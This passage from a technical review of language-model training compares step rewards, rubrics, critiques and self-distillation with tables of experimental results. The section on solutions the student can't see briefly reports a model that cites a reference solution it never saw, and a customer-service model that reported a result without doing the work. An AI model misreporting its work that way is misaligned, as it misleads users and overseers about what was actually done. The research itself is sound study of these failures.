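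Multiplying grades is also a fragile way to combine them. An attempt with ten steps graded 0.9 each scores only 0.35, and one mistaken low grade can make the reward for a correct solution very low. On harder problems, the reward model gave many correct solutions low scores.

VeriGate uses the binary reward whenever a group contains both successes and failures. If every attempt fails, it switches to step grades, which it keeps separate:

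1. Each step gets the sum of its own grade and the grades of all later steps.
2. The software subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group.
3. It divides the result by their standard deviation and gives every token in a step that step's advantage.

Suppose every attempt in a group has step grades of 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Summing the grades from each step to the end gives 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The advantages are therefore +1.75, +0.5, −0.75, −0.75 and −0.75. Training makes the two sound steps more likely and the rest less likely, although no attempt reached the right answer. GRPO would have learned nothing from this group. Before training, the smaller learner produced such groups on 46% of the problems in the MATH training set.

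Averaged over six tests, VeriGate beat plain GRPO by about 3 points with the smaller learner and 1.6 points with the larger one. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are relative, and a few low-scoring tests inflate them. Liu and colleagues' version of GRPO drops the two divisions and uses no step grades. With the smaller learner, it came within about 1.2 points of VeriGate and beat it on MATH-500, by 44.4% to 41.6%. Step grades added little in this experiment.

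Step rewards may help more on long tasks. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained agents that analyse data over many steps. With final-answer rewards alone, the reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps and the agent's choices became less varied. With step rewards added, the reward kept rising, and the agent scored higher on two sets of data-analysis tasks, reaching 78.7% on one and 64.8% on the other.

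GRPO can't distinguish between attempts with the same result when the reward is binary, so developers of agents also use step grades to separate them. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) adds step rewards that do this. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that operate a screen. It grades whether the agent carried out each action correctly and whether the surrounding group of actions helped with the task, then multiplies the two grades, so a perfectly executed but useless click gets a low reward.

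### Can final answers teach as much as step grades?

Jia and colleagues argue that step grades may add little that a learner couldn't work out from final rewards. Their main theorem shows that, under certain conditions, learning from total rewards instead of step rewards multiplies the number of attempts needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. Researchers had feared that this factor would grow exponentially.

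The four-digit lock gives an idea of why. Suppose it shows how many digits are correct but not which ones. The learner can start with 0000 and try other digits in one position at a time. If the count rises, the new digit is right, and if it falls, the old one was. This takes at most 37 guesses. A lock that shows which digits are wrong takes at most 10, and one that shows only whether the whole code is right can take 10,000. A learner can therefore work out separate grades from totals, though it takes more guesses than being given the grades directly.

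Jia and colleagues do this with regression. Their learner looks for a function r that assigns a reward to every step, so that the step rewards in each recorded attempt add up as closely as possible to its total reward R. It minimises

Σ (r(step 1) + r(step 2) + … + r(step H) − R)²

over all recorded attempts, where H is the number of steps. The function can then estimate the average reward of a new way of solving the problems. Leaving out constants and a term for the chance that the guarantee fails, the error of that estimate is at most

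H^(3/2) × √(C × log M / n)

where n is the number of recorded attempts, M is the number of candidate functions and C measures how well the attempts cover what the new solver would do. For a fixed error, n must grow with H³, which is 125 for five steps and 8,000 for twenty.

The learner could overrate one step and underrate a later one by the same amount, leaving the total correct. But other attempts reach the same point by a different route, and in those the two errors don't cancel. The proof uses this to limit the errors at each step.

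The theorem depends on four conditions:

- The learner has a fixed collection of attempts and doesn't gather new ones.
- Any situation and step that the new solver often reaches also occurs reasonably often in the collection. C is the largest ratio between the two frequencies.
- The total reward is a sum of step rewards, each of which depends only on the current situation and the step taken.
- The true step rewards are among the candidate functions.

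The second condition is hardest to meet for language models. In chess, different openings can lead to the same position, but a language model's situation is the whole text so far, so two solutions that differ in their first word never reach the same situation. The collection must therefore cover entire solutions, and C can grow exponentially with their length. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss methods that treat each token as a step.

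The third condition also excludes the usual kind of step grade. In the fraction problem, the grades add up to 2 but the final reward is 0. Giving the whole reward to the last step would satisfy the condition, but the earlier steps would then all get 0, which wouldn't locate the mistake. The lock that shows only "right" or "wrong" has the same problem, because its signal isn't a sum of grades for separate digits.

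Practical methods also don't use the algorithm in the proof. GRPO, for example, doesn't compute a separate reward for each step. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in experiments probably comes from such algorithms rather than from missing information in the final rewards. Even if they are right, developers who use GRPO could still benefit from step grades.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a learner that gathers its own attempts. If a suitable coverage condition holds, the paper's algorithm needs only about H times as many attempts as a comparable one with step rewards. But the paper also gives a two-step problem, with rewards that depend on d features, where a learner with step rewards needs a number of attempts roughly proportional to d², while one with only the total reward needs a number that grows exponentially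 with d. So whether the total reward is nearly as good as step rewards depends on the structure of the problem.

### Rubrics for tasks without a checkable answer

A letter, a summary or a piece of advice has no final answer to check. Developers can instead write criteria for each request, or have a language model write them, and give each criterion a weight. A judge, usually another language model, marks each one as met or not met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that the binary reward is the simplest rubric, with correctness as its only criterion.

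*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common formula for the total score. Good properties have positive weights and faults have negative ones. An answer earns the absolute weight of each good property it has and each fault it avoids. Dividing this sum by the total of all the absolute weights gives a number between 0 and 1, which GRPO uses as the reward.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and the rubric has these criteria:

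| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises cooling the burn under running water | +4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains when to see a doctor | +3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommends putting butter on the burn | −5 | No | No | Yes |
| Total | | 12/15 = 0.80 | 12/15 = 0.80 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

Answers A and B have different faults but get the same reward. The judge identified both faults, but adding up the scores discards that information, so training penalizes a missing warning and difficult vocabulary equally. Answer C gets two-thirds of the credit despite its harmful advice.

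*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, deals with serious faults through a veto that cancels the credit an answer has earned elsewhere. It also blends the rubric with a binary reward for the final answer:

R = α × answer reward + (1 − α) × rubric reward

A higher α gives more weight to the final answer. Developers choose α and the weights, which determine how much a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. *Open Rubric System* (2026) avoids a fixed sum. Its judge compares pairs of answers, using a general set of principles to work out which criteria matter for each pair.

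Developers can also keep more detail by applying criteria to single steps. *FaithMed* (2026) trains a medical model that searches for evidence before answering. A judge grades each search on how well it acquires evidence. If a step follows useful search results, the judge grades it on how well it appraises and applies them. Training then compares each step with others in a similar situation, so a poor search can get a low advantage even if the final answer is good.

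In the *LLM-as-a-Coach* experiments, advice usually led to better results than a score based on the same rubric, probably in part because advice gave the learner more of the judgement than a single number did.

### The direction of the correction

Even a correct step grade can show only that a step is bad, not which step would be right. If the model in step 3 of the fraction problem gives `− 7` a probability of 0.90 after `6x`, the correct `− 14` a probability of 0.04 and the wrong `+ 14` a probability of 0.06, treating each term as one token, then an advantage of −1 for `− 7` lowers its raw score by 0.10 and raises the other two by 0.04 and 0.06. The wrong `+ 14` rises more because it was already more likely, and nothing in the grade favours `− 14`.

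The model can eventually find the right direction by making more attempts. When an attempt contains `− 14`, the step with that term gets a good grade, and training makes the term more likely. Step grades speed up this search because the model can earn a better grade without getting the whole solution right. But it still has to generate the right term by chance. Text2Grad's rewards for phrases have the same limitation.

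Numerical scores can show how the model should change if they cover alternatives it didn't choose, as SDPO's advantages do. For this reason, *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) describes critiques that follow a solution step by step as a richer form of process supervision. Given the critique "The last term should be −14", the self-teacher can raise the probability of `− 14` after a single failed attempt, if it understands the critique and the critique is correct.

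## Is it the content of the explanation that helps?

A model can score higher after training with critiques even if the content of the critiques made no difference. Comparisons between self-distillation and GRPO usually change several things at once, such as the feedback, the loss, the number of attempts per problem and sometimes the model's reasoning mode. Any of these could produce the gain. A fair test changes only the text that the learner or its teacher reads, and keeps the model, method, problems and length of training the same.

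The replacement text determines what the test can show. Replacing the critique with a bare verdict tests whether it helps to tell the model more than whether its answer was right or wrong. An explanation of a different problem acts as a placebo, because it can match the original in length and style but is irrelevant. Removing the text shows how much the training procedure achieves by itself.

### A bare verdict in place of the critique

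Song and colleagues tested this on their own method, RLTF-SD, which trains a model on the answers it writes after reading a critique. They replaced every critique with a bare verdict, "Your previous answer was incorrect", or "correct" where that applied. The model learned clearly less on Knights and Knaves puzzles and on MATH500. It still had a second attempt and learned from its revisions, so those features can't explain the whole gain.

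The content of an explanation probably helps because a model told only that its answer was wrong has no information about what to change, so fewer of its revisions succeed and it has fewer correct answers to train on.

In one exception, Song and colleagues used ordinary GRPO on both attempts, without distillation, and critiques and verdicts led to about the same first-attempt accuracy on Knights and Knaves. Second attempts had not helped first ones on that puzzle anyway. The verdict test didn't include Binary Matrix, the puzzle where second attempts had helped a great deal, so a second attempt and a verdict might have been enough there.

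The test also doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of seeing the answer. Replacing the critique with a right-or-wrong verdict removes both the diagnosis and any part of the solution that the larger critic included.

### Error messages and earlier solutions

Hübotter and colleagues varied the information given to the self-teacher in SDPO, their method for re-scoring an attempt with feedback in the prompt. They trained on programming problems for 60 steps.

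| Text in the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| The model's own successful attempt, if there is one | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Adding the error output to the successful attempt made the self-teacher no better at solving the problems, but the student gained almost six points. The error output and the successful attempt probably help with different problems. In the standard SDPO prompt, the error output appears only when no attempt in the group has succeeded. If the ablation used the same rule, the combination gave the self-teacher feedback on every failure, while successful attempts alone gave it none on the hardest problems.

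Error output alone gave 39.9%, slightly below the 41.2% that GRPO eventually reached with a binary reward, although GRPO had trained for longer. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that self-distillation with raw feedback from the environment made performance worse when successes were rare. According to the paper, such feedback shows that an attempt failed but not which decision caused the failure, so the self-teacher first has to work out the cause.

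In another ablation, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over all the tokens of an attempt, which left one number per attempt, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still clearly beat GRPO, so some of the gain doesn't depend on locating the mistake. One possible reason is that when every attempt fails, the averaged numbers can still differ between attempts, while GRPO's advantages are all zero. None of these runs used a placebo, such as the error output of an unrelated program.

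### A critique that follows the model's own steps

A model can learn more from one explanation than from another, even when both contain the same correct mathematics. Kara and Ersoy trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems that it usually failed. In one run, the self-teacher read a reference solution. In a second, otherwise identical run, it read a critique of the model's attempt written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. A third run used GRPO.

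| Measure, with 12 attempts per test problem | GRPO | Reference solution | Step-aligned critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 19.7% | 30.6% | 35.8% |
| Problems where the most common answer was correct | 26.7% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| Problems solved at least once | 76.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The critique in this experiment is a full corrected solution. The critic copies the model's steps up to the first error, replaces the wrong step with a correct one, and continues in the model's notation to the final answer. The experiment therefore compares two complete solutions, one of which reuses the correct steps from the start of the model's own attempt.

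Kara and Ersoy explain the difference by looking at the advantage of each token. A reference solution often uses a different method and notation from the model's attempt. When the self-teacher has that solution in its prompt, it lowers the probability of nearly every token in the attempt, even when the whole attempt is correct. Training then penalises the model's style along with its mistakes. With the step-aligned critique, the self-teacher raises the probability of tokens in the correct steps and sharply lowers the probability of tokens just after the error.

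They suspect that this happens through copying. Language models contain induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make the model likely to continue as that passage did. Two other formats for the critique fit this account:

- When the critic quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the self-teacher copied the wrong step and approved of almost the whole attempt.
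- When the critic wrote only that a solution was correct, without repeating it, the self-teacher had nothing to copy and lowered the probability of correct steps.

The last row of the SDPO table is also consistent with this. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt lowered the student's score by about four points. The self-teacher's programs then produced the same test output as the failed attempt 30% of the time, up from 10%.

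If copying is the main mechanism, the content of the critique still matters because the prompt needs correct text in the right place, but the model may not need to understand why its step was wrong.

The evidence for the five-point lead over reference solutions is weak. The test had 30 problems with 12 attempts each, so the lead is 19 more correct answers out of 360. Kara and Ersoy also used the test results to choose the best checkpoint separately for each measure, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate a lot. The critic had the reference solution in its prompt, so the result doesn't show that a critic could do as well without one.

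Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAPD*, tested alignment without using any attempts by the student. The student learns to predict each token of a fixed worked solution. The self-teacher predicts the same token, but its prompt also contains the step of the solution that the token belongs to. Before this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 46.1% on three mathematics competitions. Training with the current step in the self-teacher's prompt raised the average to 47.9%. Using a different step from the same solution lowered it to 45.7%, and using the entire solution lowered it to 45.0%.

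This is a cleaner test of relevance, because the wrong step comes from the right solution and has the same style. The effect is small and uneven, though. Scores were 5.3 points higher with the current step than with the wrong step on the 2024 AIME, but 0.8 points lower on the 2025 AIME. Wang and colleagues also picked each method's checkpoint by its average score on the same competitions.

### A solution to the wrong problem

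The results that cast the most doubt on the value of an explanation's content come from a placebo test. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) gave the self-teacher a worked solution to a different problem from the one the student was attempting.

Qwen3 models have two modes that use the same weights. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and in direct mode it answers without one. The student in this study, Qwen3-8B, always used direct mode, while the self-teacher used either mode. One set of runs trained on 10,000 mathematics problems and another on 10,000 science problems.

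| Training | Average after mathematics training | Average after science training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 52.8% |
| Direct self-teacher, correct solution | 59.5% | 53.3% |
| Direct self-teacher, another problem's solution | 67.6% | 53.7% |
| Thinking self-teacher, correct solution | 59.4% | 60.7% |
| Thinking self-teacher, no solution | 60.3% | 60.8% |

The two columns use different sets of tests. In mathematics, an irrelevant solution produced a larger gain than the correct one. With a thinking self-teacher, removing the solution made almost no difference in either subject. The correct solution therefore can't have produced most of these gains.

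The size of the mathematics gain suggests another source. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT, a similar student competition, the untrained model averaged 19% in direct mode. After training with irrelevant solutions, it averaged 59%. *Shuffled OPSD* (Zheng and Dou, 2026) reports that the untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 61% on the same three competitions in thinking mode. The test settings weren't identical, but training seems to have raised the model's direct-mode performance to roughly the level it had already reached in thinking mode.

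Shrestha and Tessier tried to measure this by splitting the training signal in two. Let T be the self-teacher's probabilities with the solution in its prompt, N its probabilities without the solution, and S the student's probabilities. For every token,

log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S)

The first bracket is the solution's contribution. The second is what the self-teacher would contribute without the solution, for example because it is in thinking mode. If the self-teacher is in direct mode, N equals S at the start, so the second bracket is zero and the whole signal comes from the inserted text.

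That makes the success of the irrelevant solutions more puzzling, since they were the only source of the signal. Shrestha and Tessier found that inserting an irrelevant solution changed the self-teacher's predictions in a way that resembled switching on thinking mode, more so than inserting the correct solution did. Perhaps any worked example encourages careful reasoning, but the correct one also pulls the self-teacher towards the derivation it contains. The diffuse penalties that Kara and Ersoy observed with reference solutions would fit this explanation.

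The study doesn't prove this explanation. The student's predictions moved towards those of thinking mode, but they moved about as much towards thinking mode's predictions for unrelated problems. With a thinking self-teacher, the correct solution did help the 4B and 1.7B models on most of the mathematics competitions, although it made the 1.7B model worse on all three science tests. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

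Zheng and Dou repeated the placebo test with a thinking self-teacher and tested the students in thinking mode. At all three model sizes, from 1.7B to 8B, replacing the correct solution with an unrelated worked example changed the average score by no more than 0.55 points. The gains from training were also much smaller than in direct mode, between about 2 and 3.5 points. This would be expected if the large gain in direct mode came from abilities that thinking mode already used.

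They then scrambled the words of the problem for both student and self-teacher, but kept the unrelated example intact. The students did better than with the ordinary method, by 3.5 points at 1.7B, 1.1 at 4B and 1.4 at 8B. With the problem deleted from both prompts, the 1.7B student still beat the ordinary method by 2.5 points. That gain is hard to explain as the student learning to solve the problem, because neither prompt contained it.

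However, accuracy fell by between 0.7 and 2.4 points when Zheng and Dou also scrambled the words of the unrelated example. The self-teacher seems to benefit from coherent mathematical reasoning, whatever it is about. These results come from a single random seed.

### Drawing out reasoning the model already had

In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain comes from the solution and how much from the procedure. They built AMPLE-MATH, a set of 5,319 problems, each with six versions of its solution that end with the same answer but contain different amounts of reasoning. A thinking self-teacher scored attempts that Qwen3-1.7B wrote in direct mode, and the final tests used thinking mode. Before this training, the model solved about 80% of the test problems.

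| Text in the self-teacher's prompt | Average length in tokens | Gain after 100 steps, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8 |
| The answer to another problem | 13 | 1.7 |
| The correct answer | 13 | 2.4 |
| The central idea | 76 | 2.2 |
| The key steps | 284 | 2.8 |
| A polished solution | 526 | 3.1 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.5 |
| The complete reasoning | 4,916 | 2.4 |

More than half of the largest gain remained when the self-teacher was given no solution. Giving it the polished solution added another 1.3 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the comparison of six versions. Giving it the complete reasoning, nearly 5,000 tokens long, helped no more than giving it only the answer.

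Zhang and colleagues explain the gains through the weights that the direct and thinking modes share. The student writes a short, direct answer, and the self-teacher scores it as a model in thinking mode would. The student's weights change to match those scores, which also changes how it behaves in thinking mode. On this account, training makes existing reasoning abilities easier to use and adds little new knowledge. The gains support this account because they were largest on problems that the untrained model had failed in all four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode.

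The account also implies that the gains depend on which attempts the self-teacher scores. When the student wrote long attempts in thinking mode during training, the same solutions made its performance worse.

But the same study also contains evidence that the content helps. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the polished solution with one of matching length from another problem, accuracy fell by 2.0 points. Doing the same with the key steps lowered it by 2.2 points. Both differences were statistically significant, though each comes from a single training run. In SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, the complete reasoning added 2 points to the gain after 50 training steps, but by 100 steps the model was worse than before training in every version.

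A long solution may contain more than the student can use. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared full solutions, averaging 657 tokens, with short hints that named a strategy, described the problem in general terms, or gave only its category in about 18 tokens. Across three mathematics competitions, the 4B student averaged 60.3% before training, 63.4% with full solutions and 64.6% with categories. At 8B, the best hint named a strategy and beat full solutions by 1.6 points. At 1.7B, full solutions did best. Tian and colleagues repeated three conditions with three random seeds, and categories and general descriptions still beat full solutions on average at 4B and 8B. They did not test an irrelevant hint, so part of the gain from an 18-token category may again come from the training procedure rather than the hint's content.

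### Can both sets of results be right?

The two groups of experiments mostly tested different things. The studies that cast doubt on whether content matters varied reference solutions, which were written without looking at the model's attempt. A reference solution might teach the model little because it doesn't address that attempt. Showing that an unrelated solution can replace it doesn't show that a critique or an error message can be replaced in the same way.

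They also used models with plenty of unused ability. A Qwen3 student in direct mode can improve a lot by becoming more like its thinking mode, and almost any signal from a thinking self-teacher pushes it that way. Kara and Ersoy used this pairing too, so much of their 16-point lead over GRPO may come from it. The pairing can't explain the critique's five-point lead over the reference solution, because both runs had the same kind of self-teacher. In SAPD, the student and self-teacher both worked without thinking, and the relevance of the step still mattered a little.

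Some gains are hard to explain this way. The learner that Song and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has no separate thinking mode, but it did far better on logic puzzles with critiques than with GRPO. A switch to longer reasoning is also unlikely to explain SDPO's lead, because on science and tool-use problems its students wrote much shorter answers than GRPO's.

How much the content helps probably also depends on the task. Content should matter more when the model lacks information than when it only has to use what it already knows. A failed test can contain a fact about the program that the model doesn't have, such as an input that causes a crash. A solution to a competition problem adds little if the model can already solve the problem in another mode. The comparison of error messages and solutions in SDPO is consistent with this, but confirming it would require a placebo test on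 programming problems.

### A generic critique

Researchers could test whether a critique's diagnosis matters by replacing the critique with one written for a different attempt at the same problem. This would keep the length, tone and any hints about the solution, and remove only the match between the diagnosis and the mistake. None of these studies tried that, but *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) comes closest, with a method called CriticOPD.

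CriticOPD uses a separate teacher with 4 billion weights and a student with 1.7 billion. When the student gets a problem wrong:

1. The teacher, which has the correct answer, lists the errors in the attempt and suggests how to fix them.
2. The software keeps the attempt up to the end of the paragraph with the last error and discards the rest.
3. The student continues from there with the critique in its prompt.
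4. The teacher scores the new text with the critique in its prompt, and the student learns from those scores without it.

The feedback normally consists of the critique and the correct answer. The researchers changed only this feedback in the method. The figures are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Feedback | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.6% |
| Critique only | 53.7% |
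| "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." | 53.1% |
| Correct answer only | 48.7% |
| Ordinary distillation, without rewriting | About 50% |

The generic sentence kept about two-thirds of the gain over ordinary distillation. The specific critique, without the answer, added only 0.6 points to that, hardly more than the variation between random seeds. Giving the correct answer alone was harmful, probably because the student learned to state the given answer without deriving it.

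This result is weaker evidence against the content of critiques than it looks, because the students given the generic sentence had two other advantages. The software still used the real critique to decide where each student should restart, so every student resumed right after its last mistake. The students therefore still got information about location, which is a large part of what a critique provides. A stronger teacher also scored each token of the new text. In Song and colleagues' experiments, where a verdict did much worse than a critique, the learner had neither advantage.

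The critique clearly affected the teacher's scores. At 132 of these restart points, the researchers compared a continuation that corrected the error with one that carried on with it. The teacher's scores favoured the correction by 0.24 per token without the critique and by 1.47 with it. So the teacher used the content of the critique, even though little of the difference reached the student's final accuracy. To find out what the diagnosis itself contributes, researchers would have to choose the restart point without the critic, or give the student a real critique of a mistake it didn't make.

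## Do lessons from rich feedback carry over to new problems?

Training can help a model with new problems of the same kind, make it better or worse at other kinds of task, and erase skills it already had. Each effect needs its own test because a method can do well on one and badly on another. Most of the evidence comes from self-distillation in which the self-teacher's prompt includes a solution, so it is less informative about critiques and error messages.

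### Explanations can settle which rule a learner follows

The best reason to expect explanations to help comes from *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021), which used reinforcement learning to train agents in simulated rooms. The agents knew no language at the start. Each room contained four objects, and the agent earned a reward for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green object. Some agents also learned to predict a short explanation of why a choice was right or wrong. These agents solved more than 90% of the tasks, while agents trained without explanations did little better than chance in the three-dimensional rooms.

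In another version, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so an agent could earn the reward by using any of the three features. In the test, a different object was unique in each feature. Agents trained on rewards alone tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only shape or only texture chose by that feature more than 85% of the time. The rewards were identical, so the explanations determined which rule the agents applied to new cases.

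Agents that predicted explanations taken from unrelated rooms gained nothing, and neither did agents that read relevant explanations without having to predict them. Song and colleagues' RLTF-FM successfully applies a similar idea to language models and critiques. But Lampinen and colleagues' software always named the relevant feature correctly, which a critic can't guarantee on a hard problem.

The same ambiguity arises when developers train a model to behave well. If a model gets a high score for refusing to write a phishing email, it may learn to avoid fraud, or it may learn to refuse anything that mentions passwords. An example of a good refusal fits both rules, while a reason such as "this message would trick people into giving away their passwords" fits only the first. Training on reasons might therefore generalise better than training on scores or examples, but experiments with agents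 choosing coloured shapes are weak evidence for this. A model could also learn to give the right reason while acting on a different one.

### New problems of the same kind

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, point out that SDPO did best where the training problems were few or similar to one another. The 2,400 questions in the chemistry set fall into only six main types, and the test questions are of the same types. For programming, the same 131 problems were used for both training and testing.

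The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in direct mode with SDPO and with GRPO, on between 1 and 512 problems from a large and varied mathematics collection. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it scored below GRPO even on the training problems. On new competition problems, GRPO did better the more problems it had trained on, while SDPO made the model worse than before training, especially when the training set was small. Even with the full collection of about 14,000 problems, SDPO lowered the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 25% to 23%.

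Other researchers got the opposite result. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also trained models on mathematics. SDPO raised AIME accuracy from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. Li, Hong and Lan also found that SDPO did slightly better than GRPO on new problems.

The choice of which tokens the self-teacher corrects may explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues' standard version left the model's chain of thought out of the loss. When they included it, results got worse in mathematics and science but better in tool use, where the reasoning is short. Results also depended on how the self-teacher's weights were updated. The 56.4% came from a self-teacher whose weights never changed. Moving the weights 5% of the way towards the student's at every step gave only 34.4%, while copying the student's weights every ten steps and keeping them fixed in between gave 57.5%.

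### A teacher with nothing to doubt

A model that has the solution in its prompt doesn't need to hesitate, try alternatives or check its work. Kim and colleagues measured this on 100 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model usually failed, by counting ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "hmm" and "maybe".

| Added to the problem in the prompt | Correct | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
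|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its chain of thought | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, with its chain of thought | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The student learns this confident style but has to solve problems without seeing the solution. If it makes a mistake, it is less likely to write "wait" and go back.

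To see how much harm the style does, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written without help, and separately on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in the prompt. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 51.0% with the first set and to 20.2% with the second. Since every answer in both sets was correct, the harm must have come from how the model wrote them. Answers in the second set were also about a sixth as long, so this test can't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from that of writing shorter answers.

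SDPO with full solutions lowered the same model's AIME score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Kim and colleagues then ran GRPO with a penalty for using the ten doubt words, even in correct attempts. Answers got shorter and scores fell, though less than with SDPO. SDPO therefore seems to lower scores partly because the model expresses less doubt.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five thinking models with OPSD and worked solutions, and all five scored lower afterward. Averaged over three mathematics competitions, the drop ranged from 0.8 points for OLMo-7B-Think to 6.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, which was 17% of that model's original score. They also used Qwen3-1.7B to test whether the worked solutions caused the drop.

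| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, without the solution | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B itself, with the solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped only when its prompt didn't include the solution. All these runs limited training attempts to 4,096 tokens, so that limit can't explain the difference between them. Showing the self-teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it everything.

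The damage appeared mainly when the models were allowed long answers. With at most 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, but with 32,000 or more they lost that advantage and often did worse. Kaur and colleagues also looked at how the teacher scored individual words. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the student began a correction with "but", and the teacher that was shown the solution gave that word about 1/300,000 of the probability the student had. After training with this teacher, Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.9. When the same teacher wasn't shown the solution, the rate after training was 3.8.

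Kaur and colleagues say they haven't proved that this change caused the lower scores. They also found that Qwen3-4B avoided the loss when it wrote its training attempts in direct mode. Its score in thinking mode was 59.1% before training and 59.0% afterward. When it wrote its training attempts in thinking mode, that score fell to 53.2%.

Short, confident answers can be accurate. SDPO's short answers to chemistry questions were more accurate than GRPO's long ones, which often repeated the same calculation. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a model needs to express doubt only on unfamiliar types of problem.

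### Solutions the student can't see

A student can also learn to refer to the reference solution as if it had seen it. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained with OPSD that, while working on a question about averages, wrote that "the reference solution" used nine values. It then wrote that its own result contradicted the reference solution's answer. Its prompt contained no reference solution. Researchers call this leakage of privileged information. In the paper's experiment, leakage became more frequent throughout 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked in the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

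They trace the problem to the training target. Suppose that half the reference solutions to a type of problem use algebra and half use geometry. The self-teacher gives an algebraic first step a probability of 0.9 and a geometric one 0.1 when its prompt contains an algebraic solution, and the reverse when it contains a geometric one. The student has no access to the self-teacher's solution, so it minimizes its KL loss by giving each step a probability of 0.5, which still leaves a loss of 0.37.

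In general, Yang and colleagues prove that

OPSD's loss = distance from the teacher's average + I(next token; solution)

where the average is over all the solutions the teacher might have seen. The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the solution reveals about the teacher's next token. The student can't reduce it. Training keeps pushing towards algebra on one problem and geometry on the next, and Yang and colleagues argue that the model eventually starts to memorise which solution belongs to which problem.

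The theorem doesn't prove that this must happen. Ordinary fine-tuning on varied solutions also has a loss that can't reach zero, and the conflicting pushes cancel out on average. The experimental evidence is mixed. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) tracked leakage on TauBench, a test of customer-service agents, and found no increase during training. *CEPO* (2026) reports that OPSD and SDPO left a model below its untrained score on four of five benchmarks, but in Yang and colleagues' tests on questions with images, both methods scored about one point above the untrained model.

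Leaked information can also make a teacher look better than it is. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives examples from agents with hints in their prompts. In simulated household tasks, the hint ended with the action that completes the task, and some agents tried that action first. In a customer-service test, the hint included another agent's notes on prices and refunds, and a model reported a result without doing the work. So high accuracy with a hint doesn't show that the hint will teach the student anything.

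### Limiting what the teacher passes on

Yang and colleagues' remedy, RLSD, takes the direction of each update from the binary reward and uses the self-teacher only to adjust its size. In a failed attempt, every token still gets a negative advantage, but tokens that the solution makes less likely get a more negative one. In the `range` example, the penalty on `+ 1` would grow from −0.25 to −0.275. That is the largest adjustment RLSD allows at the start, and it phases the adjustment out over the first 50 steps. RLSD averaged 56.2% on five tests with images, compared with 53.9% for GRPO, a surprisingly large lead for such a small change. Unlike SDPO, however, RLSD and GRPO can't learn before the first success.

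Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, keep the distillation loss but change its target:

target ∝ teacher^(1 − α) × student^α

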